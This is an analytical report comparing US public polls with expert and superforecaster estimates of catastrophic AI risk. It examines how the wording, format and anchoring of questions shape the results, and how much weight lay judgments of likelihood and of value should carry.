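# How much weight lay hopes and fears should get in judgments about catastrophic AI risk

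## What the question is, and whose judgments are compared

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will kill a large share of humanity or cause human extinction. How large the risk looks depends a good deal on who is judging it. In September 2026 the polling firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults for *Politico* whether advanced AI could destroy humanity. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that 17% called it "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one.

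People who work on AI, or who forecast well, mostly give low probabilities of catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. In 2022, the institute asked a broader question about the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. The median "superforecaster", a person with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts, answered 1%, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

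Some of this gap may arise because people answered in words rather than numbers. Someone who gives AI a 5% chance of ending humanity could reasonably choose "moderate risk." Experts can be just as vague. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who identified superforecasters, pointed out in remarks published by Harvard Kennedy School that when they say "a distinct possibility," they can mean anything from 20% to 80%. But the 17% of Americans who answered "almost certain" put the risk far above a forecast of 1% or 10%, however loosely they used the phrase.

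The events differ too. The institute's surveys define a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Extinction is much worse and, on any consistent set of forecasts, no more likely. The 2022 study counted a fall to fewer than 5,000 people as extinction.

Legislators, regulators and heads of AI companies have to decide how much the hopes and fears of laypeople should count when experts' estimates of catastrophic AI risk are available.

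### Likelihood and valuation

A hope or fear about AI usually contains a belief about how likely some outcome is. It also contains value judgments about how good or bad that outcome would be, how much risk the benefits justify, and who may impose that risk on others.

Suppose a man wants to burn a pile of brush close to his neighbour's barn on a dry afternoon. He has fought fires for twenty years and thinks the chance of the barn catching fire is one in two hundred. His neighbour, who has little experience with fire, thinks it is more like one in five. His estimate deserves most of the weight because of his experience, though hers would deserve more if she had watched several fires get out of control on that same slope. Now suppose she accepts his number and still objects. Her animals are in the barn, he is the one who gets a tidy yard, and he could haul the brush away for the price of a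 trailer. She has made no mistake that his experience could correct. Her objection counts because the barn is hers, and it would count just as much if she knew nothing about fire.

So someone's belief about how likely a catastrophe is should count for more if it is accurate or draws on information that other people lack, while their view of how good or bad an outcome would be should count according to their stake in it.

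In practice, people mix forecasts with preferences. Someone who says "You'll burn my barn down" might be making a forecast or just saying no. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) warns that even respondents who engage thoughtfully with a forecasting question may use it to express their preferences instead of their true beliefs. A person who answers "50%" to a question about extinction may believe the odds are even, or may want AI development to slow down.

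Some poll questions are directly about what people value. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. An answer to that question can't be inaccurate in the way a rain forecast can. Questions about "concern" are harder to classify, since a person can be very concerned about something she thinks unlikely. People can also think something likely without treating it as a top concern. In a poll by the magazine The Argument (2026), 27% of registered voters said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

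Hopes also involve judgments of both likelihood and value. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI, worried about jobs, and in favour of slowing development without stopping it. Forecasters can estimate how likely the advances are, but they have no special authority on whether the advances are worth the lost jobs, or a small chance of something far worse, because that is a judgment of value.

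A decision-maker could broadly take one of three positions on lay judgments. The first is to defer to experts on risk, because the chance of a catastrophe is a technical matter and should be estimated by people who know the technology or have shown that they forecast well. The second is to treat lay judgments as evidence. Lay people may notice things that experts overlook, or may be free of interests that bias expert opinion, so their estimates should move the final number as much as their accuracy warrants, which could be very little. The third, democratic position holds that if AI developers expose everyone to a risk, everyone has a claim to a say in whether the developers may take it, however poor most people's forecasts would be.

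One can consistently defer to experts about likelihood and take the democratic view about valuation, and the case of the barn gives some support to doing so. But people can still dispute whether lay estimates of likelihood contain any information that expert estimates lack. It is also unclear how a decision-maker should treat a valuation that rests on a probability the experts think far too high, as when the neighbour objects only because she believes the chance is one in five.

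### The groups and the two projects that compare them

In this report, a lay person is someone with no professional expertise in AI or forecasting, and "the public" means lay people as a group. An expert is someone who works on AI or a related subject such as economics or AI policy, though the studies differ on who counts as an expert.

Superforecasters belong to neither group. They are generalists, distinguished, on Tetlock's account, by their habits of thought rather than inside knowledge. Most of them qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in some year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The rest qualified through high accuracy on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier research in which these people stayed accurate over several years, so luck does not explain their scores. But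 the questions were about geopolitics over short horizons, so the scores don't show whether the skill carries over to AI or to forecasts for the year 2100.

In two projects, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked more than one of these groups the same questions. The earlier project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. It had 172 questions on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and related topics, some about the next couple of years and some about 2100. The experts specialized in particular threats or in existential risk generally, so an XPT "expert" may know a lot about pathogens and little about AI.

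In the XPT, a forecasting tournament, participants gave probabilities, explained them in writing and then spent four months discussing them. They could earn money by persuading others. Some participants, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, remembered teams of about a dozen people, mostly under anonymous usernames, who exchanged written notes, often days apart. One of them would have liked live calls.

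About 42% of the experts who signed up had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. (Effective altruism is a movement concerned with doing the most good, and many of its members take existential risk seriously.) About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. These are reasons to be cautious about treating the median XPT expert as the median expert in the field, though they don't show that the experts' forecasts were wrong.

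The institute surveyed lay people separately instead of including them in the tournament. The 912 respondents were college graduates who answered without the four months of discussion, so "the public" in the XPT means educated people giving fairly quick answers.

The newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025. The institute sends its panel five or six questions roughly every month and plans to continue for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues tried to recruit the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, and 339 of them completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 people in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. Effective altruists were again more willing than others to take part, making up 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who responded. Staff of the leading AI laboratories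 were less willing, making up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who responded. The researchers weighted the answers to adjust for both differences.

LEAP also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. The researchers drew most of the public group from participants in their own earlier projects, choosing those who had stuck with demanding work over several weeks. They then sought more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education ended with high school, because that pool had few of either. Finally, they used raking, a standard polling technique, to adjust each respondent's weight, one trait after another, until the sample matched the country in age, gender, race and ethnicity, household income, education and party.

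Raking cannot correct for a trait that is not on the list. People who have already finished weeks of forecasting exercises and return to spend half an hour on another survey for $8 are probably more patient and more comfortable with percentages than the average American. (The experts typically spent 44 minutes on a survey and the superforecasters 90.) LEAP's lay respondents also see background information and historical figures before they answer, and they can win prizes for accuracy. This mostly helps the comparison with experts, because it removes some of the noise from haste or misread questions. But it also means that LEAP measures what lay people think under good conditions, which may differ from what they would tell a pollster.

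### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

The usual way to find out who forecasts well is to wait and keep score. The best-known method is the Brier score. If a forecaster states a probability *p*, the penalty is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it does not, and lower is better. Say that she privately believes the chance is *q*. Her expected penalty is then

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

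and this is smallest when *p* = *q*. She does best by stating what she believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper", and LEAP ties its accuracy prizes to rules of this kind, partly to discourage people from voting with their numbers.

The method fails for extinction because nobody would be left to record the penalty for a forecast that was too low. The only penalty that could be applied is *p*², which is smallest when the forecast is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. The same rule that rewards honest forecasts of rain would therefore reward everyone for answering "never" about extinction.

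If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors could still check the forecasts against what happened. One difficulty is that by 2100 many of today's respondents will be dead, and the decisions the forecasts are supposed to inform will be long past.

The other is that the century happens only once, whereas weather forecasters can check their daily forecasts twenty times in three weeks. If 2100 arrives with no AI catastrophe, a forecaster who put the risk at 1% will have given that outcome a 99% chance, and one who put it at 10% will have given it 90%. The result would barely favour the lower forecast, by a ratio of 1.1 to 1. Twenty comparable periods without a catastrophe would raise the ratio to nearly 7 to 1, enough to begin to judge who had been closer.

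Researchers have tried to find substitutes. Murphy and colleagues suggest relying on the people who are most accurate on short-range questions. LEAP includes questions with early and late resolution dates, partly to test whether short-range accuracy is linked to any particular view of the long run. So far there seems to be no such link. With outcomes known for 38 of the 172 XPT questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported near-zero correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk.

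The XPT also paid bonuses for predicting what other participants would forecast. These predictions can be scored immediately, and the institute is testing whether they give an early sign of reliability. But this method rewards knowing what a group thinks, and the whole group can be wrong.

The lack of a score may also change how people think. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that XPT participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views as they became less likely to be embarrassed by the outcome. They are writing about specialists and superforecasters, not the public, and they acknowledge limits on how well even skilled forecasters can predict rare or unprecedented events. People should also be most tempted to state a preference instead of a belief on questions that won't be scored for decades, since a prize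 for accuracy in 2100 gives them little incentive now.

No group has a track record of predicting extinction, so the case for deferring to experts about it has to be indirect. It has to rest on their knowledge of how AI systems work, their results on nearer-term questions, or the quality of their reasons. This does not make lay forecasts as credible as expert ones.

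## What opinion polls measure when they ask about AI catastrophe

Opinion polls supply most of the evidence about lay fears of AI. A polling firm asks a thousand or more adults the same questions and reports the weighted percentage who chose each answer. Pollsters seldom ask for a numerical probability. They usually ask people how worried they are, how likely an outcome is on a verbal scale, whether they agree with a statement, which problems matter most to them, or what companies and governments should do. The answers reflect both what people expect and what they want, but the mix varies with the type of question, and the choice of question can change the main reported percentage by tens of points.

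The polls discussed here all took place in the United States, so they don't measure opinion elsewhere. The September 2026 polls also followed public warnings from the heads of several AI companies.

### Worry

In a Quinnipiac University Poll released on 30 September 2026, 38% of the Americans surveyed were very concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival and 35% were somewhat concerned, for a headline figure of 73%. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all.

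In this wording, "could potentially" covers any chance above zero, and "somewhat concerned" is a mild reaction. The 73% therefore includes both a person who is troubled by a chance they put at one in five hundred and a person who expects the end of humanity within ten years. The figure also doesn't show which threat people had in mind. When the pollsters asked which worried them more, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said AI agents acting on their own. (In a September poll by CBS News, most people said they do worry about the second possibility.) A concern question best shows how many people are untroubled, which in this case was a quarter of the country.

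The share of people who report concern also depends on the other answers offered. In a survey of 1,099 adult citizens that ended on 2 April, YouGov (2026) let people tick as many words as they liked for their feelings about advances in AI, and 54% ticked "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". When the Pew Research Center instead asked people to weigh concern against excitement, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% took the middle answer (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*).

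Offering a middle answer changes poll results a lot. Quinnipiac's respondents had to say whether AI would do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives, and 53% said more harm while 34% said more good. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, reported by The Washington Times (2026), asked about costs and benefits and got a similar result, with 57% saying the costs were greater and 34% the benefits. But Gallup (2026) let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did, while 39% saw more harm and 9% more good. Pessimists outnumber optimists by about 1.6 to 1 in Quinnipiac's poll and by more than 4 to 1 in Gallup's, even though pessimists make up a smaller share of Gallup's respondents.

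Roser compared five surveys of this kind and found more negative than positive views in all of them. So Americans seem fairly clearly to lean negative, but the size of the majority depends heavily on the question.

### Likelihood in words

Public First's online poll for *Politico*, conducted from 13 to 15 September 2026, came closer to asking for a forecast. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 17% answered "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk, 26% saw a moderate risk, and 22% saw a very small risk or none.

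The word "terrified" in that title is an exaggeration, and so is "fear" in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The 63% includes people who answered "moderate", and a person can call a risk moderate without being afraid of it. Without them, the figure is 37%.

The poll for The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 whether extinction was "likely", and 27% said it was (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). That falls between the 17% in the later poll who said "almost certain" and the 37% who said at least "significant". If "likely" means better than even, the two results are fairly consistent, though the polls used different samples and were more than three months apart.

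People who choose "almost certain" on a verbal scale presumably think the danger is greater than those who choose "moderate" do, but the scale doesn't show how much greater. These questions, as reported, also had no deadline. Someone who thinks AI will probably wipe out humanity in the next thousand years, but almost certainly not this century, could truthfully say that extinction is likely and still agree with a forecaster who puts the risk by 2100 at 1%.

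The Express Tribune gives the Public First poll's margin of error as 2.2 percentage points. That margin describes how far a sample might differ from the population by chance. It doesn't account for wording or for the cutoff a journalist chooses when reporting the results. The same set of answers yields 17%, 37% or 63%, depending on that cutoff.

### Agreement with a statement

Some polls ask people whether they agree with a statement. In 2023 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that presses for government action on the dangers of AI, reported that 70% of voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

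Some people will agree with almost any reasonable-sounding sentence, especially if they have never thought about the subject or want to be agreeable. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. Agreeing with the sentence about extinction also means accepting that AI could cause extinction, that something can be done about it, and that the problem belongs in the same class as nuclear war. A respondent who doubts one of these claims has no way to say so.

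Pollsters can check whether respondents tend to agree with any statement by including statements that oppose each other. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) did this with moral claims about AI. They found that 49.5% of respondents disagreed that it would be wrong to create AI regardless of the potential benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it. Another statement said that, given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create AI, and 35.6% agreed. Because nearly half rejected each of the first two statements, a tendency to agree can't explain the whole pattern.

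The three results are also consistent with one another. A person who thinks building AI is allowed but not required can reject both "wrong to create" and "irresponsible not to create". Agreement questions suit such principles better than they suit forecasts, because people can accept or reject a principle, whereas a chance comes in degrees.

### Ranking AI against other problems

In The Argument's poll, 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain reports that 25% of all voters said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but did not rank it as an important issue. They made up more than 90% of the voters who thought extinction likely.

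The phrase "don't care" in Jain's title overstates what the low ranking shows. A voter who can name only two issues may rank AI third. She may think that no politician can do anything about it, or that the danger is far off and her rent is more urgent. Even so, someone who firmly believed that AI would probably kill her children would surely put it ahead of most other issues on a pollster's list. The low ranking is therefore fairly good evidence that many people who answer "likely" do not hold the belief that a careful forecaster would express as 60%.

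A question about AI alone gives the opposite impression. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that nearly 8 in 10 registered voters told Fox News it was extremely (40%) or very (37%) urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. That poll came out the day before The Argument's began. The two results are compatible, because a respondent can call every problem she hears about urgent without having to choose among them.

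In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, people rated how important it was for the government to pursue each of several goals. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About as many said the same of protecting workers, most said it of limiting environmental harm and growing the economy, and about half said it of promoting innovation. These ratings show that control matters more to people than innovation does, but not how much innovation or economic growth they would give up to get it.

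Americans also worry more about AI's effect on employment in general than about their own jobs. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 58% expected AI to have a negative impact on employment over the next ten years. When the centre polled people a few months earlier, 29% were very or somewhat worried about losing their own job or hours to AI. Since 30% were not working, that is roughly four in ten of those with jobs.

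### Choosing between policies

Policy questions come closest to measuring what people value, but here too the options offered affect the answers. When Public First gave respondents two main options, 48% said AI is already "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI without stopping it.

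The most likely explanation is that many people prefer a pause to continuing at full speed, but prefer slowing down to either. "Half of Americans want to pause AI" and "fewer than a third want to stop it" can then both be true. A legislator who read only the first claim would overestimate support for a halt, while one who read only the second might miss that 77% of Quinnipiac's respondents, including those who chose "slow down", wanted something slower than the present pace.

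Questions that offer two choices can also be worded to favor one of them. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) describes a poll in which 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted speed, even if it led to mistakes. The question paired slowness with success and speed with mistakes, so the result is not surprising. In December 2025, Fox News gave voters a stronger reason to choose speed. Its poll offered a careful approach that would manage risks or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports that about 8 in 10 still chose caution and 2 in 10 chose speed. So the preference for caution doesn't seem to come only from lopsided wording.

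Simpler questions about the pace of AI development give more consistent figures across pollsters. In the AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in a poll for *The Economist* four months earlier, and 65% said AI was advancing too quickly, 22% about right and 1% too slowly.

None of these answers reveals a person's reasons. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, said his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own. He might want AI to slow down as much as someone who fears extinction does, so counting the 64% as a vote on catastrophic risk would be a mistake. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI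 systems. That question is more specific and closer to catastrophic risk, though people could oppose those systems for economic reasons too.

### Hopes

Most polls about hopes ask about particular fields such as medicine or schools. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, the most detailed of those discussed here, asked across two waves what impact AI would have in thirteen areas over the next ten years. The centre questioned 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026 and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, most of whom took part in both waves.

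| Area | Positive impact | Negative impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical research and discoveries | 57% | 16% |
| Effectiveness of government services | 24% | 31% |
| Education and skills | 29% | 40% |
| The economy | 19% | 38% |
| Mental health and well-being | 17% | 48% |
| Employment and jobs | 12% | 58% |
| Children's safety online | 11% | 61% |
| Personal privacy and data security | 6% | 69% |

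Medicine was the only one of the thirteen areas in which optimists outnumbered pessimists. More than half of Democrats, Republicans and independents were hopeful about medicine, and people over 50 (63%) were more hopeful than those under 30 (43%). In the summer, 18% expected AI's impact on the country as a whole to be positive, 39% expected it to be negative, and 35% expected it to be equally positive and negative.

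People who use AI a lot are more hopeful about it. Among those who had used it many times or almost every day in the past month, 72% expected gains in medical research, compared with 31% of those who had not used it at all. The frequent users were evenly divided, 29% to 29%, about its overall impact on the country. Using AI may make people optimistic, or optimists may be more willing to use it, and the survey can't separate the two. Even so, Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 48% of daily users in an August 2026 survey said they were worried about AI.

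People are often both hopeful and suspicious about AI. When CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults in May, 71% thought AI companies were aiming at scientific and medical advances, and 78% thought they were aiming at more power for themselves. The poll also found that 65% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, while 18% expected it to create more. In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that majorities saw risks in AI and that fewer people saw benefits.

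Figures about hope are as vague as figures about fear. A "somewhat positive" impact on medical research might mean less paperwork in laboratories or a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The questions about hope also cover the next ten years and one part of life at a time, while the questions about destruction are open-ended and concern everyone. Comparing the 57% who expect medical progress with the 63% who see at least a moderate risk to humanity therefore can't show whether Americans think the gains are worth the risk. A pollster would have to ask that directly and specify how large the gains and the risk are.

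### How firm the answers are

People often answer questions they have never considered, forming an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One way to find out how often this happens is to ask them the same question again later.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The correlation between a person's two answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64, which means the first answers account for about 41% of the variation in the second. The correlation was 0.66 when people reported how often they had used AI in the past month. This suggests that people's views of AI are about as steady as their reports of how often they use it, and that they are clearly not guessing at random.

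Many individuals changed their answers, but the share expecting a negative impact barely moved, from 42% in the first wave to 39% in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. Most of the individual changes must have cancelled out, which is a reason to trust the national figure more than any one person's reply. A shift in the total can reflect a real change of mind. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% between the waves, and by about as much among the people who answered both times.

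The centre didn't ask about catastrophe. Views on human extinction probably waver more, since few people have reason to think about it between surveys. Some people also have no view to report, even on more immediate issues. Only 7% of Annenberg's respondents were unsure how AI would affect jobs, but 30% were unsure how it would affect competition with China. If a pollster offers no "not sure" option, some of these people will pick an answer and be counted as having an opinion.

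People can also misjudge how well informed they are. The Rutgers researchers found that respondents' actual knowledge of AI did not match how much they thought they knew.

### Sponsors with a cause

Some organisations that pay for polls want a particular result. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In its own survey (2025), half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards".

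A person can give that answer and still think that harm is unlikely. Suppose she believes there is an 80% chance of significant harm if companies build advanced AI without proper safeguards, and almost none if they use proper safeguards. If she thinks there is only a 10% chance that they will leave the safeguards out, her overall estimate of the chance of harm is about 8% (0.8 × 0.1). The survey would still count her among those who think harm is very likely.

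Respondents to the Annenberg survey, run by a university centre, were asked only what impact AI would have on the United States over ten years, and 21% said "very negative". Comparing that 21% with the other poll's half can't isolate the sponsor's influence, because the two questions also differ in the harm, the period and the condition about safeguards. To measure that influence, researchers would need to ask the same question under two sponsors' names.

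Two polls from 2023 are more closely matched. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 49% of respondents thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow and 19% were uncertain. In a poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, 72% preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up. The higher figure came from the institute, which is a campaigning group, but its poll also asked which policy people preferred rather than what they thought of the present pace.

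Campaigning groups can still produce useful data. The Future of Life Institute reported that majorities saw the benefits of highly capable AI as good reasons to develop it and the risks as good reasons not to. It also found that people who scored high on its test of AI knowledge were more likely to see the risks as good reasons not to develop it. This is weaker evidence than it seems that informed people worry more, because the test covered AI's ability to deceive humans and avoid being shut down, and people who already followed the debate about AI's dangers would tend to score well on it.

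A neutral sponsor is no guarantee of a cautious headline either. The highest figure among these recent questions about harm to humanity came from Quinnipiac, a university:

| Poll | What the question was about | Answer counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
| Same question | | Very concerned | 38% |
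| Public First, in The Express Tribune, September 2026 | Advanced AI could destroy humanity | At least a moderate risk | 63% |
| Same question | | Almost certain | 17% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Significant harm to humanity without proper safeguards | Very likely | About 50% |
| The Argument, in Jain, May–June 2026 | Humanity going extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |
| Same poll | Top two issues | AI | 6% |

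### Why 63% of people is not a 63% risk

A poll percentage is the share of people who gave a particular answer. If every resident of a town thought there was a 2% chance of a serious flood this year and called that a moderate risk, a pollster would report that 100% of residents see at least a moderate risk. If instead a tenth of the residents were certain of a flood and the rest thought it impossible, the pollster would report only 10%, even though the residents' average estimate of the chance would have risen from 2% to 10%.

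Something similar could be true of Public First's 63%. The median respondent, ranked by level of alarm, answered "moderate", by which she could have meant 3% or 30%. An estimate of 3% would be close to the experts' median of 2% for an AI catastrophe under slow progress, while 30% would be well above even their 10% for rapid progress.

The average is just as uncertain, for a different reason. If the 17% who answered "almost certain" meant a 90% chance, they alone would bring the average to about 15% (0.17 × 0.9), even if everyone else put the risk at zero. The public's average estimate therefore depends largely on whether those people meant what they said.

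## How the form of a probability question changes the answer

Pollsters can ask people for a number to find out whether "moderate risk" means 3% or 30%. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in the public survey that accompanied its 2022 tournament, the XPT. It asked the same group the question in two formats, and the answers in the second format were hundreds of thousands of times lower than those in the first.

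### Two sets of answers from the same people

The 912 college graduates first answered in percentages. Their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians. In an interview titled *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director remembered wondering what the tournament had added if random people on the internet gave much the same numbers.

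The researchers then went back to these people with a list of ten events of known probability, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time respondents filled in the X in "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

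The estimate for AI fell from 2%, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. The estimate for all causes fell by a factor of 750,000.

In both formats, though, the median for AI was a similar share of the median for all causes: two-fifths in the first and half in the second. The respondents may have had a fairly steady idea of how AI compares with other dangers but almost no idea how large any of the dangers is.

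The second set of answers is not good evidence of a considered view that the first set hid. *The Improbability Scale*, a proposal for a public scale of rare events, puts the yearly chance of a supernova near enough to have significant biological effects on Earth at about 1 in 630 million, or roughly 1 in 8 million over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. The median respondent put the chance of extinction from all causes, including war and disease, at 1 in 15 million, about half the chance of this one astronomical event. People might survive such a supernova, so the answers don't strictly contradict the astronomy. But it is hard to believe that someone who had considered the possible causes one by one would have given so low a figure.

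The institute later repeated the exercise with a shorter list that left out the least likely reference events. Several respondents then chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger told Rodriguez that these people might be badly miscalibrated, or might just mean that the risk is very low, and that he wasn't sure how their answers should change his view.

### What the gap does to an expected-loss calculation

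Suppose a safety programme would cut the chance of extinction from AI by a tenth. If we count only the roughly 8 billion people alive now, the programme saves 16 million lives in expectation when the chance is 2% (8 billion × 0.02 × 0.1), and about 27 when it is 1 in 30 million. A government willing to spend $10 million to save a life should pay up to $160 trillion for the programme in the first case and about $270 million in the second. A programme costing $1 billion would therefore be well worth funding based on answers to one form of the question, but not based on answers to the other.

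Morris (2023) describes an argument from some advocates of the precautionary principle in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. They argue that if forecasters can't reliably tell a 0.001% risk from a 0.000001% risk, society should treat the smaller risk as if it were the larger one. That rule would decide the matter in favour of caution, but it would also cover every far-fetched danger that people find hard to quantify, and no government has the resources to act on all of them.

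### Why the answers moved

Percentages are awkward for rare events because, as *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) points out, they need decimals below 1%. A person who thinks the chance is one in a million has to write 0.0001%, and many people will write 1% instead to mean "hardly any". One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results said that people mostly see percentages between 5% and 95%, as in election forecasts, and see odds in discussions of lotteries.

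This can't be the whole explanation. The graduates' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.001%, also in the percentage format. At least half of them were therefore willing to write zero or a number with at least two zeros after the decimal point.

According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, people generally see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20". To convey the same low level of worry, a respondent would then need to give a smaller probability in the "1 in X" format than as a percentage. This effect would push answers in the observed direction, but it seems far too weak to account for a factor of 600,000.

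It is also unclear which format people understand better. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes conflicting experiments with weather forecasts, some favouring frequencies and a later one favouring percentages. The "1 in X" format can mislead because a larger X means a smaller risk. For reasons like this, the 2023 guidance tells communicators not to compare "1 in X" figures that have different denominators. The institute's respondents had to make that kind of comparison with all ten reference events.

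Another explanation is that some people answer "50%" when they mean "I have no idea", a habit the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin noticed in survey answers. If a tenth of a sample did this, their answers alone would add five percentage points to the mean, but they would barely affect a median of 2%, because at least half the sample must have answered 2% or less.

Uncertainty could move the median if people who are unsure shift their answers part of the way towards some middle value, as they do in the models that *Cognitive uncertainty* discusses. Someone who privately thinks the risk is close to zero, and moves just 4% of the way towards 50%, will say 2%. So the first set of answers could come from people who thought extinction extremely unlikely but weren't sure. The second set needs further explanation, because its medians were lower than the chance of a newborn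 becoming president, and a pull towards the middle of the list would have raised them.

The obvious possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to give an answer close to a number one has just seen. Respondents had just read about lightning and presidents, and some of their answers moved with the bottom of the list when the researchers shortened it. They may also have taken the list as a hint about how large an answer the researchers expected, especially since the researchers were asking again.

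*Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) examines a related pattern, in which people judge an outcome less likely after they learn the small probability of each separate way it could happen. Its reanalysis of the original experiments found that a small subset of people who gave extremely low answers substantially drove the effect. A small subset can't have moved the institute's median that far, but half the sample could have. Suppose everyone who first answered 2% or less switched to something below 1 in 30 million, and everyone more worried kept their original answer. The median would fall by as much as it did, while the mean would hardly change. Without the individual answers, we can't tell from the medians whether worried people changed their minds or unworried people used smaller numbers to express the same belief.

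The last explanation is that people use numbers to express a mood. Karger's example is Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission at the time. By his account, when an interviewer on a *New York Times* podcast asked her for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, she said she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a low risk. Asked if she meant zero, she said no, maybe 15%. Khan was using 15% to mean "I'm not too worried", while many very worried people would give a lower figure. The respondents who picked the lowest number available, whatever it was, could have been doing the same thing.

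### Which explanations the data can separate

The percentage scale and the reference events changed at the same time, so the two sets of answers can't show how much each contributed. A clean test would need four versions of the question, and the two formats covered only two of them:

| | No reference events | With reference events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage | 2% | Missing |
| "1 in X" | Missing | 1 in 30 million |

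Commenters on the institute's announcement disagreed about what the missing versions would show. One expected most of the drop to come from the list of very unlikely events. Another thought that "1 in X" would produce low answers even with few examples. The first commenter suggested giving one group the rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and another group "1 in X" with only common events, such as a die landing on five. This test would be cheap to run and more helpful than further argument about the original result.

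The shortened list is the only evidence that isolates a single factor. It changed the examples but kept the format the same, and some answers shifted, so the examples matter for at least some people. It doesn't separate anchoring from mood, because changing the lowest number would shift the answers both of people drawn towards it and of people using it to mean "hardly any".

Researchers could separate those two explanations by adding a question with a known answer. If people who have seen the list also give far too low a figure for deaths from bicycle accidents, the examples are lowering all their estimates. If they get bicycles about right and still choose the lowest figure on the list for AI, their answer probably reflects a view of AI, though perhaps only that it doesn't worry them.

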